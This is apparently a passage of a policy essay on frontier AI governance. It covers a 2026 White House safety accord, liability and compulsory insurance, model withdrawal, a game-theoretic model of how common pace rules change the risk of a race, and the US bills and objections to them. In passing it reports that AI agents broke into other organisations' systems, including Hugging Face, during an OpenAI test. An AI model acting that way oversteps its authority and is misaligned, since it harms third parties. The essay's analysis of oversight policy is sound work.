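The US government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. A draft presidential order in May 2026 would have given it 90 days to review powerful models before release. After the industry pushed back, the signed version allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews in August, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public therefore can't check which models the reviews cover or what level of danger would trigger one.

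On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
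2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These layers fit what went wrong at OpenAI fairly well. A separate team responsible for following up alerts might have stopped the test in June, when on-call staff let it continue. The fourth layer could help when senior managers are the obstacle, because it is harder for them to withhold information from a board committee that hears directly from the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models broke into other organisations'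 systems.

The accord has no penalties, however, and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so outsiders can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one, a weakness it shares with private certification of devices.

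Voluntary promises may still work better in AI than they did for cameras, because there are only a few companies to watch and their employees can see precautions that customers can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, whereas no camera maker is reported to have lost engineers over its default passwords.

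Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published the letter. The government has since become somewhat firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

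### Liability and insurance

Liability did little to curb botnets because their victims could rarely show whose cameras had attacked them. Attacks by frontier AI are easier to trace. Hugging Face, for example, knew within about a week which company's agents had probably broken in. AI companies also have much more to lose than an anonymous camera brand. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In principle, a company worth that much could pay for a $100 billion disaster, though its value might collapse in the same disaster.

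Above some level of damage, the company can't pay, and lawyers call it judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance. It would save the public $5 billion a year on average. But the company can't lose more than $100 billion, so it would save only

(1% − 0.5%) × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

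and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

Compulsory insurance could change this. If an insurer covers the full $1 trillion and charges the expected loss, the premium falls from $10 billion to $5 billion when the company adds the safeguard. The company then gains $3 billion a year by spending the $2 billion. But if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, it charges the same premium either way, which creates what economists call moral hazard. The company then has less reason to add the safeguard than it had without insurance, because it no longer stands to lose even its own $100 billion.

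Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. An insurer can inspect its clients, make them bear part of each loss, refuse to cover careless ones, and pay for safety research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Trout expects little benefit for everyday faults, because companies already lose customers and face ordinary liability over those. Insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where the market gives companies too little reason to take care.

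Trout doubts that a suitable insurer will appear by itself and wants the government to make catastrophe cover compulsory. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the company owns and that covers nobody else. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care. A household insurer lacks this advantage with cameras.

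An insurer can't pay out more than it has, and $1 trillion would be far beyond the means of a new mutual insurer with a handful of members. No payment could compensate people for extinction. Insurers also use past losses to price a risk, and frontier AI has caused no catastrophe they could use. Liability and insurance are therefore most useful for large accidents that society would survive.

### Repair and recall

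Duties to supply updates work slowly for devices because old units stay in homes for years. They could work almost immediately for hosted AI. If a law required a new safeguard from 1 March, a host could add it for every user that day or withdraw the model. A host might still refuse to withdraw a popular model, so governments would need the power to order its withdrawal. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost at once.

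An order to withdraw an open-weight model could stop the developer from offering more downloads but could not remove copies already made. The law therefore has to apply before release, as it does with medicines. A 30-day government review before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a hosted model can still be withdrawn later. Applying the same standard to both would be too lax for open-weight models or too strict for hosted ones.

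A host that can fix a model quickly may be tempted to release it too early, so regulators could base release requirements on the worst harm the model could cause before it is fixed, rather than on the average harm over its life.

### A common rule on pace

Device laws set standards for products, but no government tried to limit how often a company could launch new ones, so the device record offers no evidence about whether a limit on pace would work for AI. The best available substitute is the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, in which Li Gan asks how much safer a common rule on speed would make three competing AI developers.

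Each of the three developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

The danger builds up over time into a total called cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A total of 1.39 corresponds to 75%. A company will accept one more month of delay only if the month lowers H by at least

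N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because each company counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. With Gan's figures the threshold is

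3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so none loses ground to a rival. Discounting is then the only reason not to delay, and the threshold falls to 0.0025, one thirty-third of its level without the rule. A delay can therefore be worthwhile for the industry even if it isn't for any company acting alone.

| Policy | Computing power spent on capabilities | Months to reach superhuman science | Probability of catastrophe |
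|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company almost stops | 35% at the other two | 20 at the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 | 53.6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The 16, 20 and 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates and are counted from when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

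Raising the safety share to 25% lowers the danger less than it would at an unchanged speed, because the companies respond by racing faster. If a common rule applies as well, the probability falls to 4.1%. Gan finds the same pattern when safety research becomes 25% more productive. At an unchanged speed, the probability would fall from 75% to 63%, but the companies speed up and it falls only to 66%. Gan therefore predicts that the White House accord can lower the risk but will not slow the race, because each company still has as much to gain from speed as before.

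The model probably understates what safety requirements can do. When the companies put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capabilities, they have none left to serve customers. They can do this only because customers bring them no income in the model. A real company that put more computing power into safety would still have to serve its subscribers, so it could not speed up its capabilities work as much.

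The row for companies that count all the danger they add is a rough guide to what would happen if liability made each company treat its rivals' losses as its own. The probability falls by more than half, to 33%, but no further because the prize for arriving first remains. The calculation leaves out losses to everyone outside the industry.

In the model, a common rule looks best when it is extremely strict. It cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, which is close to a ban, and adds 51 months, which is longer than a US presidential term. If the rule is limited to delaying progress by a year, the probability is 47%, not much lower than the 53.6% from safety spending alone. The model therefore strongly supports a near-halt, which no government has proposed, but only weakly supports a moderate slowdown by comparison.

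These are scenarios, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% spent on capabilities. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but these are for AI risk in general, not for a race at full speed. If the true figure for such a race were below about 12%, the model would not produce the assumed race at any strength of competition.

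Gan finds that a company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, and this should hold more widely. When one of the three companies almost stops, the industry gets only 27% of the safety gain it would get if all three did, because the other two keep racing and their models can still cause the catastrophe.

### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three resemble rules for devices and medicines. The speed limit is new, and would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days.

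A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model with help from the previous one. A 90-day wait doubles the cycle to 180 days. If better AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle from 10 days to 100. However fast it builds, the company can complete no more than about four cycles a year. It could keep working with its older models during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

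Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. These are real sacrifices, with no parallel among camera makers. But investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, though many things move a share price in one morning.

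The steps are small compared with the company's recent pace. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its models twice as fast as the year before. In Gan's main scenario, the other companies don't react if one of them slows down very slightly, and slow down themselves only if it slows down much more.

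Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills before Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main approach | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and reports, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
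| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, liability and limits on pace | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The first version of FRONTIER, in July, based duties on the developer's size and would have replaced differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. MONITOR is the closest to drug regulation, but it would still let companies race in the laboratory before applying for approval, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened at that stage.

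SAFE is the first bill to deal with pace directly. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight of development. It would also address the externality by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Apart from the emergency powers, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the entire race takes in Gan's scenario.

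### Objections to a common rule

AI companies can't easily agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, calling their leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The complaint has some economic logic, because customers lose if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Felstead lists such limits on output among the main antitrust concerns about safety cooperation.

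Gan notes that US antitrust guidance already weighs the benefits and harms of some joint standard-setting instead of banning it. Gan would treat agreements on safety and pace differently from agreements on prices. A law avoids most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey it haven't made an agreement with each other. Device makers didn't have this problem with password rules, which improved the product without delaying it.

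Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios reports that Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. A delay of equal length for every company would keep that company ahead.

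Capture can also make rules too weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Both suspicions are reasons to have someone other than the companies write the rules, but they are weaker reasons to have no rules, because a limit can protect the public even if it also protects Anthropic.

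Foreign rivals are a harder problem for AI than for connected devices. A country can apply a device law to every camera sold in its shops, wherever it was made, but a limit on the pace of AI development has to bind the laboratory doing the work, and an American law can't slow development in China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

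The size of the American lead limits how much delay a national rule can safely impose. If the estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by 6 to 12 months are a fair guide to China's position, a one-year delay would use up most or all of the lead. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, so its 69-month figure assumes that nobody abroad catches up in the meantime. A single 60- to 90-day wait after a new model would fit within the lead, but four such waits would add up to between eight months and a year. Longer delays would require a common rule that also binds China's developers, and each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.
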